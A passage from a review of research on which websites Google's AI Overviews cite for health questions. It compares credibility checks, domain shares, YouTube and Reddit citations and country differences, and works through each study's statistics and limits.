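| Transparency | Present information clearly and give contact details |
| Financial disclosure | Name the site's funders |
| Advertising policy | Keep adverts distinct from editorial content |

Website owners applied to the Health On the Net Foundation for HONcode certification, and the foundation let approved sites display its seal. The foundation stopped certifying websites in December 2022, so researchers who want to use HONcode now have to apply its principles themselves.

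Agnoli and colleagues considered four of the principles and kept two, authority and complementarity. A page met the authority principle if it identified an author or reviewer with credentials, or if its publisher was a government body, a university or a major academic health system. It met the complementarity principle if it was presented as supporting medical care rather than replacing it. They dropped attribution because it duplicated the JAMA benchmark, and justifiability because they couldn't code it reliably.

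### Why a page can pass and still be wrong

Justifiability comes closest to assessing whether a page's medical claims are sound. The other six checks are about transparency. An article by a named doctor recommending a useless remedy for colic would pass all six if it had references, a funding statement, a date and a line telling parents to consult their own doctor. A short, accurate page with no author, references or date could fail most of them.

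*Mapping the Reliability-Readability Gap in the Education of Patients* applied the JAMA benchmarks to chatbot answers about an eye disease. It treats the scores as a proxy for visible transparency, not as a measure of factual accuracy or clinical safety. Transparency still helps readers, who can look up a named author, follow a reference or discount advice from a company with something to sell.

JAMA scores also depend on how strictly researchers apply the benchmarks. *Quality Assessment of Health Information on Social Media* found that none of 100 websites met all four benchmarks, and the average score was 1.63. Only 6% of the sites met the authorship benchmark and 4% met the disclosure benchmark. In the data from Agnoli and colleagues, half of the pages met the authorship benchmark and about a third met the disclosure benchmark. The average score was 1.93 for cited pages and 1.99 for ordinary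 results. The two studies covered different websites, but looser rules in the second probably explain part of the gap, so scores are safer to compare within one study than between studies.

Some tools assess the information a page gives patients more closely. DISCERN, a questionnaire for rating information about treatments, includes questions on how a treatment affects quality of life and whether the page helps patients share in the decision. *Online information on bowel resection for Crohn's disease* used it to rate patient websites about bowel surgery, and their average score was 3.1 out of 5. The weaker sites focused on the benefits of treatment and neglected the risks, which none of the JAMA benchmarks would detect. Patient websites from that review made up 51.5% of the references in AI-generated search summaries on the subject.

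### How Agnoli and colleagues compared the pages

The questions came from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations that OpenAI created to test chatbots. Agnoli and colleagues kept the 3,611 that were in English, concerned a health problem, and could feasibly be answered by a medical professional. They sent these to Google word for word between 16 and 18 September 2026, using a commercial service set to English and the United States. Many were unlike ordinary searches, including 1,445 in which the team had combined several messages from one conversation into a single query.

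For each question, they collected every page that the overview cited and the first five ordinary results, leaving out videos. They chose five because earlier research suggests that people rarely read further down.

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Sent to Google | 3,611 |
| Google returned a results page | 3,610 |
| The page had an AI Overview | 3,481 |
| The overview had at least 200 characters of text | 3,474 |
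| Both lists had at least one readable page | 3,103 |

Most of the questions lost in the last step had overviews that cited nothing. These overviews were excluded from the comparison rather than scored as zero, so the results cover citation quality only for overviews that had citations.

To test the software, the team compared its decisions with those of human coders on 29 pages from three pilot questions. With six checks per page, that made 174 judgments, and the software agreed with the humans on 84% of them. Some agreement would happen by luck, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which removes it:

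κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here chance alone would produce agreement about half the time, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.68. Researchers usually call that substantial agreement.

The 84% is probably too high, because the team used the same 29 pages to adjust the software's rules. Only one person coded each page, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed.

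### Small differences in favour of the ordinary results

The overview and the ordinary results are compared separately for each question. For example, if five of the eight pages cited in an overview pass the authority check (0.625) and four of the top five ordinary results do (0.80), the difference for that question is −0.175. Every question counts equally, however many pages the overview cited.

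Agnoli and colleagues summarise these differences with a paired effect size, written d_z:

d_z = average difference ÷ standard deviation of the differences

The standard deviation measures how much the differences vary between questions. If four questions had differences of −0.2, −0.1, 0 and +0.1, the average would be −0.05 and the standard deviation 0.13, giving a d_z of −0.39. If the differences varied more but had the same average, the effect size would be smaller.

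| Check | Cited pages that passed | Ordinary results that passed | d_z |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA authorship | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| JAMA attribution | 0.48 | 0.49 | −0.06 |
| JAMA disclosure | 0.32 | 0.35 | −0.12 |
| JAMA currency | 0.63 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| HONcode authority | 0.59 | 0.64 | −0.19 |
| HONcode complementarity | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.02 |

Negative values favour the ordinary results. The differences in attribution, disclosure, currency and authority remained statistically significant after the team corrected for running six tests. The differences in authorship and complementarity could easily be due to chance.

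All of the differences are small. The largest, for authority, is about one page in 20. If the differences followed a bell curve across questions, a d_z of −0.19 would mean that the ordinary results did better on about 57% of questions and the overview on 43%. With 3,103 questions, a d_z of only 0.04 would be statistically significant, so the p-values are of very little use in judging whether a reader would notice the differences.

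The ordinary results had higher total scores on both the JAMA and HONcode checks at every level of risk and complexity that the team examined.

Authority is also the check on which the software did worst, agreeing with the human coders on 22 of 29 pages (76%). With so few pages, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 88%. If the software's mistakes were equally common on both sides of the comparison, they would make the measured gap too small, and the real gap could be about twice as large. But if the software missed credentials more often on one kind of website, such as commercial health sites, its mistakes alone could have created a five-point gap.

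### Which websites gained and lost

Agnoli and colleagues also counted which websites the pages came from. The 12 most common were:

| Website | Cited pages | Share | Ordinary results | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 2,965 | 12.5% | 1,748 | 12.1% |
| Cleveland Clinic | 1,119 | 4.7% | 1,158 | 8.0% |
| Mayo Clinic | 929 | 3.9% | 839 | 5.8% |
| CDC | 689 | 2.9% | 495 | 3.4% |
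| NHS | 364 | 1.5% | 442 | 3.1% |
| WebMD | 471 | 2.0% | 200 | 1.4% |
| Healthline | 416 | 1.8% | 181 | 1.3% |
| Ubie | 329 | 1.4% | 129 | 0.9% |
| Harvard | 233 | 1.0% | 175 | 1.2% |
| Healthdirect | 173 | 0.7% | 185 | 1.3% |
| Johns Hopkins Medicine | 173 | 0.7% | 172 | 1.2% |
| MedlinePlus | 186 | 0.8% | 131 | 0.9% |

Three companies had a significantly larger share of the overview citations than of the ordinary results: WebMD, Healthline and Ubie, which runs an online symptom checker. Six hospitals and public bodies had a significantly smaller share, including the Cleveland Clinic, the NHS and Healthdirect, the Australian government's health information service. The NIH had about the same share of both. Its share includes both advice for patients and the research papers in its PubMed databases, which can be hard for parents to understand.

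Hospitals look less neglected in the raw counts. The overviews cited the Cleveland Clinic almost as many times as it appeared in the ordinary results, and they cited the Mayo Clinic and the CDC more often. These sites' shares fell because the overviews also cited many other pages. The NHS is the clearest exception, since the overviews cited it fewer times than it appeared in the ordinary results.

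Agnoli and colleagues conclude that overviews favour commercial health publishers at the expense of academic and government sources, but the table supports only part of this. The nine hospitals, universities and public bodies account for 37.0% of the ordinary results and 28.9% of the cited pages, a difference of about eight percentage points. The three companies gain only 1.6 of those points. The other 6.5 went to websites outside the top 12, which supplied two-thirds of all the cited pages. The team didn't publish a breakdown of those sites, so they could be anything from small hospitals to supplement blogs.

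The smaller share for these nine institutions could explain the whole gap in authority. Their pages should pass the authority check almost automatically because of who publishes them. If they all passed, the published averages imply that about 42% of the remaining cited pages and 43% of the remaining ordinary results also passed. By this rough estimate, pages from other websites did about equally well in both lists.

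### Why the audits disagree

Agnoli and colleagues say their results differ from those of Xu and colleagues partly because rating a whole domain is coarser than checking each page. But Agnoli's team also counted websites, which is a domain-level measure, and the ordinary results did better on that too. They would also do better if the 12 websites above were ranked by the tiers that Hu and colleagues used, which place hospitals above commercial health media. Aral's team also rated whole domains and found overviews less credible than ordinary results, though their searches covered many subjects.

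The figures for individual websites are even clearer evidence that the measure isn't the main cause. In Hu and colleagues' data, the Mayo Clinic and nhs.uk both had larger shares in overviews than in ordinary results, but in Agnoli and colleagues' data, both had smaller shares. These figures are simple counts that don't use credibility ratings, so something else about the studies must differ. Healthline had a larger share in overviews than in ordinary results in both audits.

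Nobody has scored the same links with both page checks and domain ratings, so it is unclear how the choice of method affects the results. Agnoli and colleagues have released their data, which would make this fairly easy to test.

#### The number of links on each side

The three audits compared lists of very different lengths:

| Audit | Links per overview | Ordinary or first-page links per search | More credible sources |
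|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 3 | 10 | Overviews |
| Xu and colleagues, health only | 11 | 37 | Overviews |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 7.5 | 4.3 | Ordinary results |

In each case, the shorter list did better. This also fits the earlier finding that overviews no longer had an advantage when Xu and colleagues counted only the first few links on the page. Grossman and colleagues compared two lists of about equal length and found no clear difference for searches about politicians.

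This pattern makes sense if the most credible pages tend to be near the top of Google's ranking, because a longer list then includes more of the weaker pages below them. The data from Agnoli and colleagues show how this could work. About 48% of the readable ordinary results in their comparison were also in the overview, but those shared pages made up only 27% of the overview's citations. Suppose 76% of the shared pages passed authority, compared with 52% of the pages found in only one list:

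- ordinary results: 0.48 × 0.76 + 0.52 × 0.52 = 0.64
- cited pages: 0.27 × 0.76 + 0.73 × 0.52 = 0.59

These figures match the published averages. In this example, the pages that appear only in the overview are no worse than those that appear only in the ordinary results. The overview scores lower only because it has more unshared pages. The team didn't publish the real pass rates for shared and unshared pages, so they could be different.

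So list length alone could reverse the result, but this is still untested for health questions. A fair comparison would use the same number of links from each, such as the first five citations and the first five ordinary results. Until someone does this, the right baseline depends on what we want to know. The top five ordinary results are a good stand-in for what people would read without an overview, while the full page shows everything Google offers them.

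#### Forum threads and videos

Agnoli and colleagues left out pages that their software couldn't read, which were 14.0% of the ordinary results and 11.7% of the cited pages. They also left out Reddit and Quora threads because they couldn't retrieve the full text. In the audit by Hu and colleagues, Reddit threads made up 12% of the ordinary links but very few of the overview links, which was a major reason why overviews did better.

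A Reddit thread would normally fail the authority check because it has no author with identifiable credentials. If these threads had made up about 8% of the ordinary results and none of the overview citations, including them would have lowered the ordinary results from 0.64 to 0.59 and closed the gap with the overviews. At the rates Hu and colleagues found, the overviews would have been ahead by two or three points.

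This could plausibly reverse the authority result, but we can't tell whether it would. Reddit may be less common in the top five than in the top ten, and long medical questions may bring up fewer forum threads than questions about baby care. The unreadable pages also include sites that block automated access, and some of those could be hospitals or journals. The effect on the other checks is harder to predict, because a Reddit thread shows its date and so could pass the currency check.

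Leaving out videos could favour either the overviews or the ordinary results. Deda found that YouTube was the most cited website in German health overviews, with 4.43% of citations, but ranked only 11th in the ordinary results (eWEEK, *YouTube Leads Google AI Overviews Citations for Health Queries*). If the same were true for the HealthBench questions, adding videos would probably widen the ordinary results' lead. But in the American data from Hu and colleagues, YouTube was slightly more common in the ordinary results than in the overviews. Any new comparison would also need a rule for hospital videos, which have credible publishers but no article text to check.

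#### Long and short questions

Agnoli and colleagues repeated the page checks on only the 1,714 questions of 44 words or fewer. The effect sizes for authority (−0.19) and disclosure (−0.12) didn't change, while the small difference in attribution disappeared. Very long questions therefore don't explain why the ordinary results did better.

Even so, a question of 30 or 40 words is much longer than most of the searches in the audits by Hu's team and Xu's team, and nobody has run the page checks on searches as short as those. The audits also covered different health topics and took place up to 17 months apart, so Google may have changed how it picks sources between them. The published data aren't enough to separate the effects of topic and timing from the others.

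### Source types in clinical studies

Clinical researchers often sort sources by the kind of organisation that publishes them, such as universities, governments, companies and medical practices. This avoids scoring credibility, and it would show which kinds of organisation published the pages cited from outside the top 12 websites. The most relevant recent studies either don't sort AI Overviews' citations this way or sort chatbots' citations instead.

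In *The Utility of Google's AI Overview in Answering Anatomy-related Search Queries*, Ahmad, O'Malley and Gardner (2026) studied 120 overviews with 2,731 citations and described most of the sources as recent and reputable. The five most cited sources supplied more than 46% of the citations, compared with about 26% for the top five websites in the data from Agnoli and colleagues. Anatomy is a narrower subject with many standard reference works, so its sources may be more concentrated than those for questions about symptoms or treatment.

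In a larger study of source types, *Trust, truth and transparency*, Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026) put six questions about general surgery to nine chatbots in August 2025, with and without a request for references. They sorted the resulting 1,249 references into seven types. The three researchers, all clinicians, rated the quality of each source themselves on a scale from 1 to 5.

The mix of sources varied greatly, even between two versions of the same product. ChatGPT-5 took 54% of its references from health information portals, news sites and blogs, and its sources averaged 2.39 for quality. ChatGPT-5 Think, which reasons for longer before answering, took 47% from journals and other articles, and its sources averaged about 4.5. Sources cited by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 3.48 without a request for references and 3.74 with one.

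Answers about cancer cited more journal articles, professional societies and charities, while those about weight-loss surgery cited more health information portals. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that the web has more commercial material about weight-loss surgery. Including more questions about cancer in an audit of AI Overviews could therefore change the mix of sources it finds.

The Gemini result is only a rough guide to AI Overviews, because Grossman and colleagues found that the two shared few sources for the same queries. The clinicians' ratings may partly reflect the publisher's reputation, since the scores closely followed the type of source.

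*Evaluating ChatGPT's Utility in Biologic Therapy for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* uses nearly the same categories to compare Google's web search with ChatGPT-4o on treatments for lupus, an autoimmune disease:

| Type of source | Google web search | ChatGPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | 4 | 29 |
| Government | 4 | 2 |
| Medical practice | 5 | 1 |
| Commercial | 2 | 9 |
| Social media | 5 | 7 |
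| Total | 20 | 48 |

ChatGPT-4o took 60% of its sources from academic publishers, compared with 20% for Google's web search. It also used a higher share of commercial sources (19%, compared with 10%), but Google had only two commercial sources, so that difference could easily be chance. The two systems answered different sets of questions about lupus, which could explain some of the difference in academic sources.

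## YouTube, Reddit and other user-made content

YouTube was the most cited website in health AI Overviews in two studies, one of German searches in December 2025 and one that included American searches in May 2026. Reddit threads are common in the ordinary results, but overviews rarely cite them. The credibility measures in the previous sections don't work very well for videos or Reddit threads. Agnoli and colleagues left both out of their page checks, and Hu and colleagues put all social media in their lowest tier.

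### Why one rating doesn't fit a platform

Rating a whole domain works best when one organisation is responsible for everything on it. A children's hospital and someone selling a fake cure both publish on youtube.com, so a single rating will be wrong for one of them.

Researchers can sometimes tell the parts of a site apart by their web addresses. In the scores that Xu and colleagues used, Facebook's news section has 0.833, about twice the score for the rest of the site. That doesn't work for YouTube, because a video's address usually doesn't show who uploaded it. Researchers have to look up each video's channel and judge the channel as they would a website.

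Forum threads are even harder to rate, because dozens of people may post on a single page. A thread about reflux could include good advice from a nurse and a dangerous remedy from someone else, and an overview might use either.

Platforms also distort lists of the most cited websites, because all YouTube channels count as one site while each hospital counts separately. Zha and Chang (2026), in *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, counted channels as well as domains. YouTube was the top domain in their American health searches, but the most cited channel, from the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, had 53 of the 11,944 citations in the whole study.

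### The German study

SE Ranking ran 50,807 German-language health searches from Berlin in December 2025 and collected 465,823 citations from the overviews. That is about 11 per overview, the same as the median Xu and colleagues found for health. These were the five most cited websites:

| Website | What it is | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Video platform | 20,621 | 4.43% |
| NDR | Public broadcaster | 14,158 | 3.04% |
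| MSD Manuals | Medical reference work from the drug company Merck & Co. | 9,711 | 2.08% |
| NetDoktor | Consumer health site with articles reviewed by doctors | 7,519 | 1.61% |
| Praktischer Arzt | Job site for doctors that also publishes health articles | 7,145 | 1.53% |

Deda, who wrote up the study for SE Ranking, says AI Overviews cited YouTube 3.5 times as often as NetDoktor, but the published counts give a ratio of 2.7.

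SE Ranking sells software that tracks which websites appear in AI answers, and the write-up recommends it twice. The company benefits if website owners believe overviews and ordinary results draw on different sources, because they then have a reason to track both. The counts may still be accurate, but this interest is a reason to look closely at how the company chose its categories and comparisons.

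YouTube was the 11th most linked site in the ordinary results, with 5,464 links. If that figure covers ten results for every search, YouTube had about 1.1% of the ordinary links, roughly a quarter of its share in overviews. However, SE Ranking left out the special boxes in which Google often shows videos, so someone looking at the whole page would have seen more of YouTube than its rank suggests.

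### Which sources the company trusted

SE Ranking sorted the citations by the type of organisation behind each website. It called nine types "more reliable":

- hospitals and large clinics
- private medical practices and specialised clinics
- health insurers
- charities, health associations and foundations
- certified health information sites, and those linked to governments or hospitals
- pharmacies, including online ones
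- academic research and medical journals
- German government institutions
- foreign and international government institutions

These supplied 34.45% of the citations. The other 65.55% came from sources such as commercial sites, uncertified health portals, blogs and platforms like YouTube.

The categories may rate some sources too high and others too low. Online pharmacies count as more reliable even though they have products to sell, whereas Hu and colleagues put health shops in their lowest tier. A hospital's video counts as less reliable because it is on YouTube. But moving every YouTube video into the more reliable group would raise that group's share only to 38.9%.

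Deda describes the less reliable sources as lacking formal medical review or evidence-based safeguards. A site's type isn't enough to establish that, since some commercial publishers have doctors check their articles. The write-up doesn't say how the company checked its labels or what share of the ordinary results came from reliable sources, so the 34% figure can't show that overviews use worse sources than the links below them.

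Journals supplied 0.48% of the citations, German government institutions 0.39%, and other government institutions 0.35%. Together these are the "around 1%" repeated in news coverage. That total seems to leave out gesundheitsinformation.de, which Deda calls the government's official health portal.

Counting the portal as a government source would roughly double the combined share, from 1.2% to about 2.5%, as estimated from the published figures. YouTube and NDR together had 34,779 citations, which was 38.1% of the citations for the ten most cited websites, so those ten had about 91,300. The portal had 6.4% of these, or about 5,800, which is 1.3% of all citations. It can't be in the German government group, which had only 0.39% in total. It was probably among the health information sites linked to governments.

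Even 2.5% is low, but overviews did cite other medical publishers. The reliable group as a whole had nearly eight times as many citations as YouTube. Deda also gave high or very high marks for trustworthiness to seven of the nine websites that were among the most common in both overviews and ordinary results.

### Who makes the videos

The study followed a Guardian investigation into misleading health overviews, after which Google removed some of them, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Health AI Overviews Cite YouTube More Than Any Hospital Site*. eWEEK reports that Google responded to the YouTube findings by saying that overviews are meant to show high-quality content in any format, and that health authorities and licensed medical professionals publish on YouTube. Google also said that results from German searches don't apply to other regions.

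SE Ranking's own data offer some support for the first part. The company found that 24 of the 25 videos overviews cited most often came from medical channels, such as those of hospitals and health organisations, and that 21 carried a clear notice that a licensed or trusted source had made them.

The channel counts from Zha and Chang point the same way. They cover English-language health searches from 11 countries:

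| Channel | What it is | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Mass General Brigham | US hospital group | 53 |
| Temple Health | US health system | 48 |
| UC Davis Health | US health system | 37 |
| UHN Toronto | Canadian hospital group | 34 |
| Cleveland Clinic | US hospital group | 32 |
| MedSurge India | Health video channel | 28 |
| Horizon Health Network | Canadian health system | 25 |
| GoodRx | Company that helps people find cheaper medicines | 24 |
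| Doctor O'Donovan | One doctor's own videos | 23 |
| The Infographics Show | Animated videos on all sorts of subjects | 20 |
| Nucleus Medical Media | Medical animation company | 19 |

The six hospital groups and health systems account for 229 of the 343 citations, or two-thirds. Google is right that credible organisations make many of the cited videos, but it evidently doesn't limit health citations to those organisations.

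The counts may come from very few videos, because Zha and Chang sent the same 120 English queries from every country. A video that Google cited for one query in all 11 countries would count 11 times. The Infographics Show could have reached 20 citations with two videos, and Mass General Brigham 53 with five.

Both lists also cover only the most cited videos or channels, which may be better than the rest. According to Deda, the 25 videos were less than 1% of the YouTube links that overviews cited. A hospital's explanation of high blood pressure can be cited for hundreds of searches, while a wellness influencer's video might be cited only once. Thousands of videos like the influencer's could outnumber the hospital's videos without any of them appearing near the top of a list. A random sample of a few hundred YouTube citations would give a much better estimate of how many come from medical channels.

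Zha and Chang suggest that YouTube's ranking may determine which health sources overviews use, because the Mayo Clinic was the most cited institutional website in their American searches but isn't among the top YouTube channels on their list. Another possible explanation is that the Mayo Clinic has fewer suitable videos on the 12 topics they searched for.

The second part of Google's reply is weaker because YouTube's lead isn't limited to Germany. Zha and Chang also found YouTube in first place in the United States and in many of the other countries they studied. The exact German percentages may still not apply elsewhere.

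Hannah van Kolfschooten, who researches AI, health and law at the University of Basel, told the Guardian that the German results suggest visibility and popularity matter more than medical reliability. *Is YouTube the Most Cited Domain in Google AI Overviews?* (Moraru, 2026) reports that 69.3% of the longer videos in data from Profound, another company that sells software for tracking AI answers, had fewer than 10,000 views. This casts some doubt on the popularity of individual videos as an explanation. However, the data cover all subjects, not only health, and don't rule out that YouTube benefits from being a popular website.

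### Has YouTube's share grown?

In April 2025, YouTube was less common in overviews than in the ordinary results. Hu and colleagues found 33 YouTube links among 3,779 overview links on pregnancy and baby care (0.9%) and 351 among 14,634 ordinary links (2.4%). A two-proportion test gives a z of −5.9, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Later studies found much higher shares in overviews:

| Source | Date | Searches | YouTube's share of overview citations |
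|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | April 2025 | US, pregnancy and baby care | 0.9% |
| Deda | December 2025 | Germany, health | 4.4% |
| Xu and colleagues | March to April 2026 | US, trending searches on all topics | 5.5% |
| Moraru, using Profound's data | August to October 2026 | US, all topics | 8.75% |

The figures rise with every study, but they measure different things. The first two rows differ in country, language and subject as well as date. German has fewer web pages than English, which could leave more room for videos. Subject matters a lot too. In Profound's data, YouTube appeared in 45.9% of answers about consumer electronics and 3.0% of those about casual dining.

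Hu's team probably recorded only the first three or so sources in each overview, which may also explain much of the difference. BrightEdge's *AI Engines Choose YouTube 200x More Than Any Other Video Platform* puts YouTube's average position in AI Overviews at 6.3. If YouTube usually appeared that far down in 2025 too, Hu's team would have missed most of the videos. The ordinary results had no such cut-off, so the cut-off could even have reversed the comparison between the two lists.

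Evertune, which sells a marketing platform for AI search, tracks the same products over time, which can give better evidence of a trend. Robinson (2026), in *YouTube Ascendant on Google's LLMs*, uses Evertune's data to report that YouTube's share of citations roughly tripled in AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode between October 2025 and April 2026, while its share in ChatGPT and Perplexity was more stable. The data aren't specific to health.

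Together, these figures make it likely that overviews cite YouTube more than they did in early 2025. They don't show how much of that growth happened in health searches, or whether a parent asking about reflux now sees more videos. Finding out would require repeating the 1,508 questions from the pregnancy audit and recording every source this time.

Short-term swings make comparisons between two dates even less reliable. BrightEdge recorded a 32.8% fall in YouTube's figure for AI Overviews in one week, but YouTube was still the most cited website afterwards.

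#### Share and coverage

Some published figures for YouTube are several times higher than those in the table because they measure coverage, which is the percentage of overviews that cite YouTube at least once. In Profound's data, YouTube had 8.75% of the citations but appeared in 37.2% of the overviews. BrightEdge's figure of 29.5% also measures coverage, although the company labels it "citation share" elsewhere on the same page.

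A website with a small share of all citations can still appear in many overviews, because each overview has many citations. In the German study, about 41,700 overviews had 20,621 YouTube citations, so at most about half of them cited YouTube. The true figure is lower if some overviews cited several videos, but it could still be far above YouTube's 4.43% share of citations.

### Reddit, Quora and Facebook

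In the pregnancy audit, Reddit supplied about 12% of the ordinary links, or 1.2 threads per results page, while all message boards combined made up less than 1% of the overview links. Quora supplied about 216 ordinary links (1.5%) and nine overview links (0.2%).

This fits the limits on user-made content Google announced in 2024. The early cut-off in the overview data could have hidden some threads, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A year later, when Xu and colleagues opened every overview fully, Reddit still had only 0.87% of citations across all topics.

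Xu and colleagues counted links to Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Quora, Reddit, Threads, TikTok, X and YouTube as user-made content. They left out Wikipedia because its editors enforce shared policies. Under this definition, a hospital's YouTube video counts as user-made, so the results measure how often Google cites these platforms, not amateurs.

| Links to these platforms | AI Overviews | Everything on the first page |
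|---|---|---|
| All topics | 14.2% | 49.9% |
| Health | 10.7% | 26.7% |

Health had the smallest gap of the 19 topics, mainly because its first pages of results had the fewest platform links. Google seems to limit social media in health searches generally, and more so in overviews than on the rest of the page. The health figures come from only 74 overviews, which contained 90 platform links.

Differences in method may explain why these results appear to contradict SE Ranking's German study, which found YouTube more common in overviews than in ordinary results. Xu and colleagues counted every link on the first page, which probably included video boxes and rows of social media posts, while SE Ranking counted only the ranked links. Xu and colleagues also combined all the platforms, so YouTube could be more common in overviews while Reddit and Facebook are less common.

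YouTube supplied 5.5% of the citations in Xu and colleagues' data, and Facebook and Instagram supplied about 3.7% each. Half of the searches were about sport, and teams and athletes post a lot of news on social media, so the Facebook figure is a poor guide to health searches.

Xu and colleagues also found that platforms made up only 3.4% of the citations from domains missing from the first page, compared with 18.5% of those from domains that were on it. The team matched domains, so a single YouTube link on the first page makes every YouTube video in the overview count as being on the page. Since platforms are on so many first pages, few of their links could count as missing. The gap is therefore not good evidence that Google avoids user-made content when it looks beyond the first page.

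Overviews may have started to cite social media more since then. Semrush's *AI citations to social media & UGC grew 52%* reports that these citations grew by that much in Google's AI products and fell 44% in ChatGPT. Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI cites social media 52% more, ChatGPT 44% less*, adds that YouTube was the most cited social platform in AI Overviews, Reddit was the most cited in ChatGPT, and TikTok gained in all four AI products studied. Semrush sells search-marketing tools, and the growth figure isn't specific to health.

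### Does Google favour its own platform?

Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns YouTube and earns money from the adverts on it. An overview that links to a YouTube video instead of a hospital's website keeps the reader on an Alphabet site. Zha and Chang call this vertical integration and say it seems stronger in overviews than in ordinary search. But they don't compare the two directly, and only remark that the first ordinary result for a typical health search isn't a YouTube video.

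Grossman and colleagues did make that comparison, for 7,439 general searches. Overviews cited youtube.com and google.com for a larger share of searches than the ordinary results did. The difference was significant on McNemar's test, which uses only the searches where the two lists disagree:

χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b is the number of searches for which only the overview cited YouTube, and c is the number for which only the ordinary results included it. If b were 900 and c were 600, χ² would be 300² ÷ 1,500, or 60. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. With the same total of 1,500 searches, even a split of 800 to 700 would be significant, with a χ² of 6.7, so a significant result doesn't necessarily mean the preference is large.

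The google.com citations in this finding may have little to do with health. *Google Is AI Mode's No. 2 Cited Domain, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) attributes the site's high rank in AI Mode to Google-hosted cards about local businesses and products. If AI Overviews use the same cards, many of the google.com citations would be for shops and restaurants.

Other companies' AI products cite YouTube much less than Google's do. In the Profound data that Moraru reports, YouTube ranked first in AI Overviews and AI Mode, third in Perplexity, 79th in Claude and 361st in ChatGPT. Its share was 8.75% in AI Overviews, 0.94% in Perplexity and 0.03% in ChatGPT. This is the strongest evidence for the charge that Google favors YouTube, which it owns, because there is no obvious reason for the results to differ so much by company if each system simply selected the best sources.

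Access to the text of videos could explain part of that gap. Peec's *YouTube in AI search* describes cases in which Google's AI Mode took its answer from a video's description or automatic transcript. Google can read this text for every public video. If its competitors can't do so as easily, they would cite YouTube less even if they rated it just as highly. Google would still benefit from owning YouTube, but without having designed its systems to favor it.

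YouTube's dominance of online video also partly explains why AI Overviews cite it so often. BrightEdge found that YouTube's nearest video competitor, Vimeo, had 0.1% of citations. An overview that includes a video for variety will therefore nearly always link to YouTube. This doesn't explain why Google picks a video over another written page.

Facebook, Instagram and TikTok may have reduced their own visibility by blocking Google-Extended, which opts sites out of Gemini. Grossman and colleagues found that all three block it and that Gemini never cited them. Sites that use the opt-out also tend to appear less often in AI Overviews. YouTube appeared more often in Gemini's citations than in ordinary search results, and more often still in AI Overviews.

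Google's AI Overviews cite YouTube more often than its ranked links include it, and far more often than competing products cite it, at least across general topics. None of these studies shows that Google designed its systems to favour YouTube, or that videos displaced better health pages.

Hospitals that publish the same advice as both an article and a video would provide a good test of whether AI Overviews favor YouTube. The Cleveland Clinic, for example, has a large website and one of the most cited health channels. The evidence would be much stronger if overviews selected its videos over equally relevant articles more often than other search systems did, even when all of them had the transcripts.

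## Differences between countries, languages and Baidu

Most of the audits so far used English searches from the United States. Elsewhere, AI Overviews can cite very different websites for the same question. Zha and Chang found that 48.2% of the sources cited for English health queries in Australia were local, compared with 0.2% in Nigeria. In South Korea, the local share rose from 2.7% to 36.4% when they asked in Korean instead of English.

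Location also affects whether people see an overview. Aral and colleagues sent the same English queries from 243 countries and territories. In late 2025, overviews appeared for 55% to 70% of the queries in most places that had the feature, but for only 7.4% in Iceland. Google showed none in France, Turkey, Iran, China or Cuba.

### How Zha and Chang counted local sources

Zha and Chang chose 12 health topics in four groups and used Google Trends to find the ten most popular queries on each in May 2026.

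| Group | Topics |
|---|---|
| Common conditions | Hypertension, cancer, diabetes |
| Controversial or stigmatised | Depression, long Covid, hantavirus |
| Legally variable | Abortion, gender-affirming care, HIV |
| Traditional Chinese Medicine | Herbal medicine, acupuncture, cupping |

They sent these 120 queries to Google in English for 11 countries, using a commercial service that simulates the searcher's location. For Japan, Malaysia, Singapore and South Korea, they also sent translations. China blocks Google, so they sent Chinese translations to Baidu, the country's largest search engine. That makes 120 × (11 + 4 + 1) = 1,920 searches, which produced 11,944 citations.

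A source counted as local if its web address had the country's ending, such as .au for Australia or .ng for Nigeria. American sites rarely use a country ending, so a source counted as local to the United States if its address ended in .gov or .edu, or if it belonged to the Cleveland Clinic, Johns Hopkins, the Mayo Clinic or the CDC.

| Country | English queries | Translated queries |
|---|---|---|
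| Australia | 48.2% | |
| United Kingdom | 41.3% | |
| United States | 33.7% | |
| Canada | 27.7% | |
| Japan | 16.6% | 57.5% |
| Singapore | 11.5% | 40.2% |
| Norway | 8.5% | |
| Malaysia | 4.6% | 42.1% |
| South Korea | 2.7% | 36.4% |
| India | 2.3% | |
| Nigeria | 0.2% | |

The American figure isn't comparable with the others, because WebMD and Healthline don't count as local in the United States even though they are American companies. In Australia, an online shop with an .au address does count as local. Americans may well see more sources from their own country than Australians do.

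Elsewhere, the rule misses every local organisation with a .com or .org address, as well as local material on foreign platforms. A video from the channel MedSurge India counts as foreign in India because it is on youtube.com, and a Nigerian study of hypertension counts as foreign in Nigeria if the overview links to it in the American PubMed database. The shares for India and Nigeria are therefore minimums. Even so, Nigeria's 0.2% is strikingly low. It would be only one or two links if Nigeria's overviews had about as many citations as the average country's.

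Zha and Chang also used a regression to estimate how country and topic each affected the sources cited. They report more "localized" citations for topics such as HIV, diabetes and depression than for cancer, and fewer for cupping. But the outcome they describe combines local sources with major American and international institutions, so a Nigerian overview that cited only the CDC would score 100%. The topic results are therefore better evidence of how often overviews cite established institutions than of how often they cite local ones.

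### Why the language of the query matters

The simplest explanation for the rise in South Korea is that Korean health sites publish mostly in Korean, so Google has few of their pages to choose from when the query is in English. Searching in Korean also excludes most American pages.

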